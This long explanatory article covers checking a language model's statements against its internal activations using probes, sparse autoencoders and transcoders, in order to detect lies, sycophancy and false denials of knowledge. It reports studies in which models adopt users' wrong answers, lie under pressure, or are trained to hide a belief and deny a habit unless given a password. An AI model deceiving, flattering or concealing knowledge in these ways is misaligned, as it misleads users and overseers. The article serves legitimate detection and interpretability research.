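# Checking What a Language Model Says Against What It Knows, Using Sparse Autoencoders and Transcoders

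## What it means to check a model's statements against its internals

A large language model writes text one small piece at a time, and for each piece it computes many numbers, called activations, that users never see. Checking a model's statements against its internals means reading these activations to find out whether the model's computation contradicts what it has just written. The two can disagree because a model can give a false answer to a question it is able to answer correctly, or deny having information that it uses elsewhere. Researchers can read activations with sparse autoencoders and transcoders, which are extra networks trained on the activations of a finished model. Both re-express the model's computation as a short list of active features, each meant to represent one concept. A sparse autoencoder describes the state of the computation at one point, and a transcoder describes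 what one part of the network does to that state. Methods that use a model's internals are called white-box, and methods that use only its text are called black-box.

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) studied a simple case of the problem in four frontier models. They selected multiple-choice questions that a model answered correctly when it saw only the question and the options. Then they asked again, adding a sentence in which the user said they believed a particular wrong option. The models often switched to it. In a wider comparison, half the questions were of this kind, and the other half were ones the model had first got wrong and for which the user suggested the right answer. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's option 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time.

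Shapira and colleagues tested whether models adopt a user's wrong answer out of flattery, that is, whether they still have the right answer but say what the user wants to hear. They told the models that only an independent grader, never the user, would see the reply. The user's wrong option pulled answers toward it by about the same amount. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, found a compatible result in open-weight models. A stated answer, right or wrong, moved the model's answer, while merely re-asking almost never repaired a mistake. So perhaps the models treat the user's remark as evidence and give it too much weight. That seems plausible, but behaviour can't settle it, because a model gives the same letter whether or not its answer has changed internally.

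### Four things that can come apart

Checking a model's statements against its internals requires distinguishing what is true, what the model can recall, what it represents as true in the current context, and what it says.

Whether a statement is true depends on the world, and the model may lack the relevant information, as with an event that happened after its training data ends. Asking the model questions gives only a lower bound on what it can recall. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 answers per question from three open-weight models and trained a classifier on the models' activations to score each answer for correctness. The classifier ranked right answers above wrong ones more reliably than any score computed from the models' output probabilities, by 40% on average in relative terms (57% for Gemma, only 14% for Llama). For 9% of the questions, it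 ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced that answer in 1,000 tries. Recognising a right answer is easier than producing it, but the activations still contained information that the model's text did not reveal.

A conversation can change what a model represents as true about one topic while leaving the rest of its knowledge mostly unchanged. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a direction in the activations of Google's Gemma 3 27B that separated factual from non-factual answers. They then gave the model a scripted conversation in which it talks about the power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. Afterwards, answers to basic science questions were still mostly on the correct sides, but answers about chakras had swapped sides. The researchers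 lean toward interpreting this as role-play rather than a lasting change in what the model knows.

Suppose the question is which city is the capital of Australia. The true answer is Canberra, and the familiar ways of getting it wrong then look like this:

| | Can recall | Represents as true here | Says |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Sydney | Sydney | Sydney |
| Lie | Canberra | Canberra | Sydney |
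| Sycophancy | Canberra | Canberra or Sydney | Sydney, because the user did |
| Denial of knowledge | Canberra | Canberra | "I don't know" |

A test that only counts false answers can't distinguish errors from lies, so a model can seem more honest just by knowing more. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measured accuracy and honesty separately. Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest under pressure (−0.60).

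Sycophancy requires more than agreement with the user. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) illustrates this with dialogues about 18 − 12. If the user proposes 6 and the model answers 6, the model genuinely agrees. If the user proposes 5 and the model answers 5, this looks like sycophancy only if the model can do the subtraction. Even then, the answer could fit either of two entries in the table, because the model may still represent 6 as true or may now represent 5 as true. If it still represents 6 as true, its answer is also a lie in the sense of the table's second row.

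*BrokenMath* (2025), a benchmark that asks models to prove false theorems, tries to rule out the possibility that a model sincerely believes the theorems. When the researchers asked a small model, Qwen3-4B, to prove the opposite statements, which are true, it complied in 97.7% of cases. The researchers take this as clear evidence of sycophancy. The result shows that the instruction determines which proof the model attempts, but it doesn't show what the model represents as true while writing either proof.

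Denials of knowledge are the hardest statements to judge from text. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained a version of Qwen 3.6 27B to believe that its user is a woman and to hide that belief. When asked for a French translation of a sentence about a trip to the bakery, the model used feminine forms. But when asked whether the user was male or female, it replied that it had no information about the user's gender. The reasoning trace, which is the text the model writes before its answer, showed that this denial was false, but often there is no trace to read.

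EleutherAI, a research group that entered a 2026 lie-detection contest called Aletheia's Quest, built a simpler test. It collected 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B answered correctly five times out of five and 60 that it got wrong every time, then paired all 120 with the same reply, an apology for not knowing the answer. The reply is a false denial for the first 60 questions and true for the other 60.

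### What counts as a lie

*Liars' Bench*, a collection of tests for lie detectors that Kretschmar and colleagues published in November 2025, defines a lie as a statement that a model generates and believes to be false. Others have since borrowed this definition. To establish what the model believes, the researchers ask it a question repeatedly, with nothing in the prompt that encourages a false answer. If the answers agree, they count as the model's belief. The researchers then put the model in a situation that gives it some reason to lie, and they label a reply as a lie if it contradicts the belief. In one situation, the model is instructed to convince the user of something false about itself, such as that it is human, and in another it is asked whether it knows how to carry out a hazardous task (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, *Beyond Liars' Bench*, 2026).

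This definition is relative to the model's belief, meaning the answer it gives when it isn't under pressure, whether or not that answer is correct. Ren and colleagues use a similar procedure, with three neutral questions per fact and two indirect ones where the answer is binary. If the answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief about the fact, so nothing it says about it can count as a lie.

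The weak point is that the neutral question and the supposed lie occur in different contexts. The procedure measures what the table calls recall, then assumes that the representation has not changed. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, give a case where this assumption looks wrong. They told Google's Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, a different company's model. Gemini then claimed to be Qwen and was very hard to persuade otherwise, but this effect went away when the prompt said "pretend". The procedure would count "I am Qwen" as a lie because it differs from Gemini's usual answer, but Smith and his colleagues think the prompt probably changed the model's belief.

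Cooney and colleagues define lying more strictly than Liars' Bench does. They require the model to know, in the context where it makes a statement, that the statement is false. By this definition, a model trained to say the sky is green would not be lying if it had come to believe the claim, or if it had learned to say it by reflex with no sense of asserting anything false.

*The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives four conditions for lying under the traditional definition. A person must make a statement, believe it is false, address it to someone else, and intend that person to believe it. The statement does not have to be false. In a story by Sartre, a prisoner tries to mislead his interrogators by telling them that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. The comrade happens to be there, but the prisoner has still lied.

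Liars' Bench drops the intention to deceive from its definition of lying, and an example from EleutherAI shows the consequences. A model remarks that Ankara is in Turkey, announces that it will now give a deceptive answer for the exercise, and states that Ankara is a city in Luxembourg. That is a lie by the benchmark's definition but not by the traditional one, since the model has just told the reader not to believe it. Ren and colleagues include intention in their definition, but instead of testing for it in each reply, they build scenarios in which a false reply could plausibly mislead somebody. Similarly, an internal signal that a statement is false would be evidence of what the model believes, and evidence of intent would have to come from elsewhere.

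### What there is to read inside a model

Checking a model's internals is useful because its text may contain no evidence that a statement is false. In *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, FAR.AI's Deception Team (2026) trained a model to use the word "incidentally" whenever it answers a physics question and to deny having this habit. When questioned, the model denied it convincingly unless the questioner gave a password. The team argues that a model that deceives selectively and stays consistent across many situations probably needs some internal representation of the truth it is hiding. A fixed reflex to answer "no" would not need one, so in that case the argument gives less reason to expect that the model's internals would reveal the deception.

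A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers, often several dozen. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. The residual stream is the running total of these numbers. Each layer takes the stream as input and adds its result back in, so the stream after layer 20 contains the sum of the first 20 layers' contributions. A typical layer adds to the stream twice. Its attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and its MLP layer then processes each token's activation separately, using simple units called neurons.

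A probe is the simplest instrument for reading an activation. Researchers collect activations for claims they know to be true and claims they know to be false, and train a small classifier to tell the two apart. The usual choice is logistic regression, which computes

P(true) = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the activation, w is a list of learned weights of the same length, b is a constant and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations, the truth direction, and the probe measures how far along it a new activation lies.

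A probe finds whatever separates its training examples, which may not be truth. Lampinen and colleagues first fitted a probe on plain factual questions. When they told the model that it was opposite day and every answer should be reversed, the probe classified true answers as false and false answers as true. The probe may have learned which answer the model was supposed to give, so they refitted it with opposite-day examples in the training set. The reversal in the chakra conversation appeared even with the refitted probe.

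The standard score for such detectors is AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen honest statement. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing, and anything below 0.5 means the detector tends to score honest statements higher than lies. On EleutherAI's 120 identical apologies, three other language models acting as judges reached between 0.66 and 0.76 from the transcript alone, even though the wording of the apologies gave no clue to which were lies. EleutherAI traced the result to the questions, because a judge that can answer a trivia question can guess that Gemma can too. This inference can be useful, and in the contest itself black-box detectors came close to white-box ones. But it relies on what similar models tend to know, so it could fail where the suspect model has knowledge the judge lacks.

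### The steps of a check

A white-box check tries to get that information from the model being checked. *The Hypocrisy Gap* (Shiromani, Chaudhury and Kunda, 2026) applies most of the procedure to sycophancy, so its design is a convenient guide.

1. Record the activations. They save the residual stream at one chosen layer while the model handles two kinds of prompt. The neutral kind states a question and a candidate answer and asks whether the claim is correct. In the pressured kind a user proposes the wrong answer, and the model has to explain its thinking and end with a verdict on whether the user is right.
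2. Decompose them. A sparse autoencoder turns each activation into a short list of active features. Whatever it fails to reproduce, the reconstruction error, is lost to the rest of the check. A transcoder does the corresponding job when the question is how one feature led to another.
3. Read off a signal. They train a probe on the features from neutral prompts, some with true claims and some with false ones, which gives a truth direction.
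4. Compare the signal with the statement. They score the model's explanation under pressure along the same direction, and subtract that from the score for the true claim under the neutral prompt. A large gap together with a verdict in the user's favour is the pattern to expect from a model that has the right answer and argues for the wrong one.
5. Test the signal causally. Change it during a run and see whether the output changes in the way the interpretation predicts.

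Shiromani and colleagues call what they measure "internal belief", but warn that this is shorthand for alignment with a learned direction. When such a signal counts as belief is a separate question with its own criteria. Tran's results show why the warning is needed. Tran fitted a probe on a model's first answers, froze it, and followed its score through the next turn of the conversation. On Qwen2.5-7B, the score rose when the model switched to the correct answer, but also when it repeated a wrong one. The probe was tracking whether the model would stick to its answer, so anyone using it to measure truth would have been misled. The finding had some support on Llama-3-8B but did not hold up on new questions in four other models, so it does not apply to language models in general.

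A signal can predict an answer without helping to produce it, so the check also needs a causal test. One such test is steering, which means adding a direction to the activations during a run and watching the output. Another is to remove part of the model. Shapira and colleagues picked out 1,000 weights, among billions, that seemed to support sycophantic answers in Llama-3.1-8B, and did the same in Qwen2.5-7B. With those weights set to zero, the models gave in to users less often and their general abilities stayed largely intact. But they also became less willing to accept corrections from credible sources, even when the corrections were right. The weights therefore affected more than sycophancy, which the sycophancy examples alone would not have revealed. An intervention that works on one prompt also may not work on another. Lampinen and colleagues found that steering along the same direction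 could push a model's answers one way at one point in a conversation and the opposite way at another.

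## How a sparse autoencoder turns activations into features

A white-box check uses a sparse autoencoder because the individual numbers in an activation rarely mean anything on their own. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a vision model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and one in the paper's own small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem in attention heads and in neurons in biological brains.

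The residual stream is even harder to interpret. In principle, one could mix its numbers together with a linear transformation and build the reverse transformation into the weights applied to them, and the model's output would stay the same. So there is little reason to expect any single number to correspond to a concept.

### Superposition

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is the superposition hypothesis, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) set out and tested on very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They assume that a model represents each concept, or feature, as a direction in activation space, and that an activation is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its strength. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with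 n. A model can therefore store far more features than it has neurons if their directions overlap slightly.

Elhage and colleagues trained a network to store five features in two numbers. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs of opposites. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature with strength 1 also registers as about 0.31 on each neighbour. This interference causes little error if the features are rarely active together, and the network can filter some of it out.

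Superposition probably isn't the only cause of polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues give a counterexample with one on-off neuron and four features that never occur together, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model can assign the correct token a probability of 1 a quarter of the time, and otherwise must split the probability evenly among three tokens. Its average loss is (3/4) ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for two features, the model always splits the probability between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69. Training would therefore produce a neuron with two meanings even without superposition. Partly for this reason, the team stopped trying to build models whose neurons each have one meaning and worked on decomposing models that were already trained.

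### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

If the hypothesis is right, each activation is a sum of a few directions from a long list, and the task is to recover that list. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) did this with a sparse autoencoder, a network with a single hidden layer. They ran two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, over web text and saved between 5 and 50 million activations from a chosen layer. In the residual stream, each activation is a list of 512 numbers for the smaller model and 1,024 for the larger. Training the autoencoder on these activations took less than an hour on one GPU.

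The encoder turns an activation x into a list of feature strengths c, and the decoder turns c back into an approximation of x:

c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀc = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + …

Each row of the matrix M is the direction f of one feature, and M usually has more rows than the activation x has numbers. Multiplying M by x measures how far the activation points along each direction. The bias b shifts each measurement up or down, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. The result, c, is the reading of which features are active on this token and how strongly.

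Training adjusts M and b to minimise

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

The squared error is small when the features rebuild the activation accurately. The other term is the L1 norm of c, which equals the sum of the strengths because none of them is negative. It penalizes feature activity, so the autoencoder learns to use few features per token, and α sets the weight of this penalty. Cunningham and colleagues also fix the length of every row of M at 1. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller, without reducing the number of active features.

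Some early sparse autoencoders use the same matrix for encoding and decoding, on the assumption that the direction that detects a feature is about the same as the direction that defines it. Most later designs use two separate matrices.

### A worked example

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, x = (1.2, 1.6), and the dictionary has three directions: f₁ = (1, 0) for Australia, f₂ = (0, 1) for capital cities and f₃ = (0.6, 0.8) for Canberra.

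Using f₃ alone at strength 2.0 rebuilds the activation with zero squared error, and so does using f₁ at 1.2 together with f₂ at 1.6. The L1 norm is 2.0 for f₃ alone and 2.8 for the pair, so the penalty favors f₃, and the result is "Canberra".

A dictionary without f₃ would decompose the same state into "Australia" and "capital cities", with a reconstruction error of zero. If the model had just said that the capital is Sydney, someone using this dictionary to check whether the model had the right answer would find only the topic of the question, and could not tell from the error that anything was missing.

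The autoencoder can also make the opposite mistake. If the model had represented Australia and capital cities as two separate ideas, with strengths 1.2 and 1.6, the activation would be identical, and the reconstruction with the least total activity would still be "Canberra". Elhage and colleagues note that an activation can have several valid reconstructions when more features are active at once than the model's packing allows for. Using the sparsity penalty to choose between them assumes that the one with the least total activity is right.

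The encoder does one multiplication, without comparing these alternatives. Here it gives 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0 for the three features. With no bias, all three would be active, and the reconstruction would be (2.4, 3.2), twice what it should be. Biases of −1.2 on f₁ and −1.6 on f₂ would fix this, but they would also make every other reading of those features too low by the same amounts. Real activations have so many dimensions that most directions overlap much less, though the problem doesn't disappear.

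Bricken and colleagues chose this crude encoder on purpose, because the more powerful algorithms available for the task might recover features that the model itself can't access. A sparse autoencoder is built much like one of the model's own MLP layers, so it should extract features about as well as those layers do, which seems like the right limitation for finding out what the model knows.

### Setting the number of active features

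The L1 penalty also makes feature strengths too small. In the example, using f₃ alone at strength c gives a loss of (2 − c)² + αc, which is lowest at c = 2 − α/2. With α at 0.2, the autoencoder would give f₃ a strength of 1.9 instead of 2.0. This happens because the penalty is meant to limit the number of active features, which researchers call L0, but it also increases with the strength of each feature.

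Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, removed the penalty and set the number of active features directly. Their TopK design keeps the k largest encoder outputs, sets the rest to zero, and trains on the squared error alone. With k = 1, the example gives f₃ a strength of exactly 2.0 without needing biases. They used this design to train an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. A common problem at that size is dead features, which stop activating during training. In their tests, up to 90% of features died without countermeasures, while 7% died in the largest autoencoder with countermeasures.

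A drawback of TopK is that it keeps the same number of features for every token, however simple or complex the activation is. It can also drop a feature just because others are stronger, which could be a problem for a check that depends on a weak signal.

Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, gave each feature its own threshold instead. Their JumpReLU function leaves a value unchanged if it is above the threshold and sets it to zero otherwise. With every threshold at 1.7, the example again gives f₃ alone, at 2.0. The loss adds a fixed charge for each active feature:

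L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖c‖₀

Ordinary gradient descent can't train the thresholds, because changing one slightly usually has no effect on the output and the gradient is therefore zero. Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead estimate a gradient from values close to the threshold. On Google's Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU reconstructed activations at least as accurately as TopK for the same number of active features. But the two designs' features were about equally interpretable in both human ratings and automated scoring.

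### How features get their labels

Training produces numbered directions without labels, and there are far too many for people to examine. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) gives the usual number as between 100,000 and 10 million per model. Researchers therefore have a language model write the labels.

Cunningham and colleagues used a procedure that OpenAI researchers had developed for neurons:

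1. Record a feature's strength on every token of 50,000 short pieces of web text.
2. Show GPT-4 five of the 20 pieces with the highest activations, with the strengths marked, and have it suggest what the feature responds to.
3. Give that description to GPT-3.5 and have it predict the strengths on ten other pieces, five with high activations and five chosen at random.
4. Take the correlation between predicted and actual strengths as the feature's interpretability score.

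Scores varied a lot between features. A feature labelled as the letter W and words beginning with it scored 0.55. One labelled "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, so its label was useless for prediction.

To see whether the autoencoder had helped, the researchers scored 150 features from each of several methods. The alternatives were the original numbers in the residual stream, random directions, principal component analysis (PCA), and independent component analysis (ICA). PCA finds the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most, while ICA looks for directions whose values have a distribution far from a bell curve. Autoencoder features scored much higher than the alternatives in the early layers, but they were about level with ICA by layer 4 and barely better than the alternatives in the final layer.

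The advantage may fade because sparse autoencoders work less well in late layers. The scoring method could also be the cause, since it uses only the text that activates a feature, and late features are often easier to explain by their effect on the output. For example, the tokens that one feature in the last layer of Pythia-70M promotes most are all forms of the closing parenthesis.

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, changed how labels are written and tested. They show the labelling model 40 passages drawn from a wider range of activation strengths, because labels based only on the strongest examples tend to be too narrow. They then test the label as a classifier in two ways. In detection, another model reads the label and picks out the passages that activate the feature. In fuzzing, it judges whether the tokens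 highlighted in a passage are the ones that activate the feature. A label scores better on these tests if it helps the model rule out text that doesn't activate the feature as well as recognise text that does, which is important because a typical feature is inactive on almost all text. Labelling a million features this way costs about $200.

They also score labels that describe a feature's effect on the output. One feature in Gemma 2 9B makes the model produce words connected with reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description. *From Input to Output* (2026) describes a feature that responds to text about cats and pushes the model toward affectionate language, so "cat" and "cute" would each describe only half of what it does. The paper proposes an agent that chooses experiments on both the input and the output side before writing a label. Interpreting features reliably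 remains an open problem, and a label that describes one feature accurately may also fit many others.

### Patching features

To find out whether features affect what the model does, Cunningham and colleagues used a task called indirect object identification. The model reads that Alice and Bob went to the store and that Alice gave a snack to somebody, and it should continue with "Bob". They also ran the model on a version of the sentence with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob" and saved the feature strengths. Then they ran the original sentence again and replaced the strengths of selected features with the saved ones. This is feature patching, and at token i it changes the activation to

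x′ᵢ = xᵢ + Σⱼ (c̄ᵢⱼ − cᵢⱼ) fⱼ

where c holds the strengths from the original sentence, c̄ those from the altered one, and the sum runs over the selected features j. If the features carry the relevant information, the model's predictions should move toward those it made for the Vanessa sentence.

The researchers patched features in layer 11 of Pythia-410M, using an algorithm to rank them by their effect on 50 examples. To shift the predictions by a given amount, they needed fewer features and smaller changes to the activation than when they patched PCA directions. An autoencoder trained without a sparsity penalty (α = 0) did not have this advantage.

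However, the sparser dictionaries couldn't bring the predictions as close to the target, no matter how many features the researchers patched. This is probably because the patching formula changes only the part of the activation that the features capture, so the reconstruction error from the original sentence remains.

That error can be large. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations at layer 2 of Pythia-70M with their reconstructions, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40, which is roughly like choosing among 40 equally likely next tokens instead of 25. When Gao and colleagues did the same with their GPT-4 autoencoder, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Losses this large mean that the features these autoencoders find are not a complete list of the model's features. Cunningham and colleagues mention the hope that a complete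 list could one day guarantee that a model won't deceive anyone.

They also found no sign of a single correct list of features. As they varied α, reconstruction accuracy and sparsity traded off smoothly, with no abrupt improvement in fit at any value.

### Open suites

Training autoencoders for every layer of a larger model takes a lot of compute, so many researchers download a ready-made suite. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released *Gemma Scope*, a suite of more than 400 autoencoders with over 30 million features in total. They used more than 20% of the compute that went into training GPT-3, but still called the technique immature. Two months later, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) released *Llama Scope*, a suite of 256 sparse networks for Llama 3.1 8B that includes both autoencoders and transcoders. They trained with TopK and then switched to a threshold, so that a feature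 is no longer set to zero just because others are stronger. The newer suites are *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), which also has transcoders for every layer, and *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026).

| Suite | Models | Features per dictionary | Sparsity rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, every layer; 27B, three layers | 16,000 to 1 million | JumpReLU |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B, every layer | 32,000 or 128,000 | TopK, then a threshold |
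| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 from 270M to 27B, every layer | 16,000 to 1 million | JumpReLU |
| Qwen-Scope | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, every layer | 32,000 to 128,000 | TopK, with k = 50 or 100 |

People talk to the chat version of a model, so a suite of autoencoders is more useful for checking statements if it covers that version. Gemma Scope 2 covers the base and chat versions at every size, and its autoencoders for the chat models were trained further on those models' own replies to users. The suite includes Gemma 3 27B, the model in EleutherAI's test with 120 identical apologies. Only one of the seven models in Qwen-Scope is a chat model, and Llama Scope's autoencoders were trained on the base model.

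All four suites are for models with open weights. Outsiders can't train an autoencoder on a closed model because they can't record its activations. Google DeepMind, one of the main suppliers, may also make fewer improvements in the future, since its *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* mentions that the team has given basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

### What a feature reading asserts

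Lieberum and colleagues call the learned directions "latents" to distinguish them from the concepts the model may use. The more common word "feature" blurs this difference. A reading of 2.0 on f₃ means only that, at one layer and on one token, the encoder gave 2.0 for a direction that helps rebuild activations. The label "Canberra" adds that text about Canberra tended to activate the same direction elsewhere. The feature could be active because the model has recalled the answer, because the user has just mentioned the city, or because the model is writing that Canberra is not the capital.

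A label based on the text that activates a feature also doesn't show how the feature affects the model's output. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) looked at the tokens each feature promotes and counted how often the top ones form a coherent group, such as different spellings of one word. On average, about 24% of features in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in the 9B model passed this test. These shares depend on cutoffs that they chose, but the test does pick out features with predictable effects. In Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, switching off a feature that passed changed the score of its top token more than switching off a comparable feature that failed, in 88 to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model. If the Canberra feature passed such a test, a checker would know that it makes the word "Canberra" more likely, but not whether the model takes Canberra to be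 the capital.

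## How transcoders show which features produce which

A sparse autoencoder can show that a "Canberra" feature is active just after an MLP layer, but not whether the layer produced it by combining "Australia" with "capital cities" or by responding to the user's mention of the city. A second autoencoder on the layer's input would show which features were active beforehand. It would still be hard to trace which of them produced the "Canberra" feature, because the layer contains thousands of nonlinear neurons and one feature can involve many of them.

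Researchers can switch off an earlier feature and see whether a later one changes, but they learn only about the prompt they tested. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a feature for Polish surnames that helps activate a later feature on one prompt. English surnames might activate the later feature too, and on other prompts Polish surnames might not activate it. Gradients have the same limitation, because an MLP layer's response to a small change depends on the rest of its input.

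### Imitating a layer

Their solution is the transcoder, a wide, sparse network that imitates one MLP layer. It takes the same input x as the layer and computes

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

where z is the list of feature strengths. Every feature has two vectors. Its encoder vector, a row of W_enc, determines what the feature responds to. Its decoder vector, a column of W_dec, is what the feature adds to the output, in proportion to its strength. Training minimises

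L = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

A transcoder is trained with the same loss as a sparse autoencoder, except that the target is the layer's output instead of the autoencoder's own input. Each transcoder feature therefore describes a small part of what the layer does.

A transcoder has a harder task than a sparse autoencoder because it isn't given the output it has to match. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares the two methods on a model whose MLP layers are built from known sparse features, so the results can be checked against the true features. The transcoder did better on every metric in every configuration, even though the autoencoder's dictionary was large enough to hold the true features exactly. Perhaps the layer's input helps the transcoder by ruling out decompositions that rebuild the output but don't match how the layer produced it.

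### The contribution of one feature to another

With transcoders in place of MLP layers, the effect of one feature on another takes a single multiplication. Take a feature in a later layer with encoder vector f_enc. If it is active, its strength is f_enc · x plus a constant, since ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged. Because the residual stream x is a running total, f_enc · x splits into one term for each earlier part of the model. The term for an earlier MLP layer is f_enc · MLP(x_earlier). If that layer's transcoder is accurate enough, its output can stand in for the layer's, and the term splits again into one for each transcoder feature j:

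contribution of feature j = z_j × (f_dec,j · f_enc)

Here z_j is the strength of the earlier feature, which depends on the prompt. The dot product measures how well the direction that the earlier feature writes matches the direction that the later feature reads. This weight depends only on the trained transcoders, so it is the same for every prompt. (Models also rescale activations before each layer. Dunefsky and colleagues treat this as multiplication by a constant, which they measure during the run.)

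Suppose two earlier features feed into a later "Canberra" feature. One responds to questions about Australia's capital. It has strength 3.0 and weight 0.5, so it contributes 1.5. The other responds to text that has already mentioned Canberra. It has strength 0.2 and weight 2.0, so it contributes only 0.4 despite its stronger connection. On this prompt, the "Canberra" feature is active mostly because of the question. If the user had just named the city and the strengths were swapped, the contributions would be 0.1 and 6.0, and the feature's activity would be poor evidence that the model had recalled anything.

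The formula covers features on the same token. Information from other tokens arrives through attention heads, the separate units that make up a layer's attention part. A head computes a score for how much to take from each earlier token, and a matrix W_OV determines what it takes. The contribution of an earlier token s, with residual stream x_s, is

score × (W_OVᵀ f_enc) · x_s

The vector W_OVᵀ f_enc works like a new encoder vector at the earlier token, so the calculation can continue from there. Dunefsky and colleagues hold the attention score fixed at its value from the actual run, so they can trace what a head moved between tokens but not why it attended to those tokens.

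To find a whole circuit, researchers start from one feature and calculate how much every earlier feature, head and token contributes to it. They keep the few largest contributors and repeat the calculation from each. After a set number of rounds, they merge the resulting paths into one graph, adding up contributions where paths share a connection without counting any twice. This search is greedy, so it can miss a path made up of many small contributions.

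Researchers can also estimate which tokens activate a feature without running the model. They multiply the feature's encoder vector by the model's token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the start of the computation, to score how strongly each token would directly activate the feature. Dunefsky and colleagues call this a de-embedding. For one feature in the first layer of GPT2-small, the highest-scoring tokens included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that the feature responds to Polish and other Eastern European surnames.

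### Tests on small models

Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders and autoencoders on three models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They replaced one MLP layer's output with each network's approximation of it and measured how much worse the model predicted text. For a given number of active features, the transcoders did at least as well as the autoencoders, and their advantage seemed to grow with model size. The comparison may slightly favour transcoders, because they used transcoders to choose the learning rate for both methods.

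*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* compares the interpretability of 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from a sparse autoencoder, both for the same layer of Pythia-410M. The researchers looked for a pattern in the text that activated each feature, without knowing which network it came from. They found a clear pattern for 41 transcoder features and 38 autoencoder features, which is too small a difference to show that transcoder features are easier to interpret. But 16 of the 38 autoencoder features responded to a single token regardless of context, compared with 6 of the 41 transcoder features.

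They then applied the method to a behaviour of GPT2-small that earlier work had traced largely to one late MLP layer. Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", the model tends to continue with a number above 37. The transcoder features that mattered most in that layer responded to years in a certain range and promoted the years after it. When the researchers kept only the top few features or neurons and switched off the rest, a handful of features recovered most of the model's performance, while matching that took many more neurons. Adding the 24th feature, which promoted all years about equally, made performance drop sharply and eliminated this advantage until they removed it. Even the full transcoder didn't match the original layer.

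In a stricter test, the researchers tried to explain features without seeing any of the text that activates them. They picked nine features at random from the ninth layer of GPT2-small and used only circuits and de-embeddings. One feature's inputs included a semicolon at the current token and a surname, a year and an opening bracket at earlier tokens. The researchers correctly guessed that this feature responds to semicolons in academic citations.

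Five of the nine guesses were right, two were mostly right and two were wrong. One of the five correct guesses was that the feature would be largely uninterpretable. In one of the wrong guesses, the researchers said that a feature responds to biology as a subject of study, but it also responds to chemistry, psychology and economics. In the other, they said that a feature responds to phrases such as "with a total estimated", but it responds to local context more generally. Circuits can therefore help researchers work out what a feature does, but nine features are too few to give a reliable success rate.

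One of the partly correct guesses reveals a problem with the transcoders. A feature that responds to "caught" had a strength of 19.97 on "He was caught" and only 0.81 on "He caught the ball". When the researchers replaced all the earlier MLP layers with transcoders, the strengths were 16.45 and 9.00, so most of the model's sharp distinction between being caught and catching was lost. A check could go wrong in the same way if the difference between a true and a false statement depended on such a detail.

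### Skip transcoders and cross-layer transcoders

Part of what an MLP layer does is close to a plain linear transformation, which a transcoder has to imitate using its limited number of active features. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, added a separate linear path for this part:

f(x) = W₂ TopK(W₁x + b₁) + W_skip x + b₂

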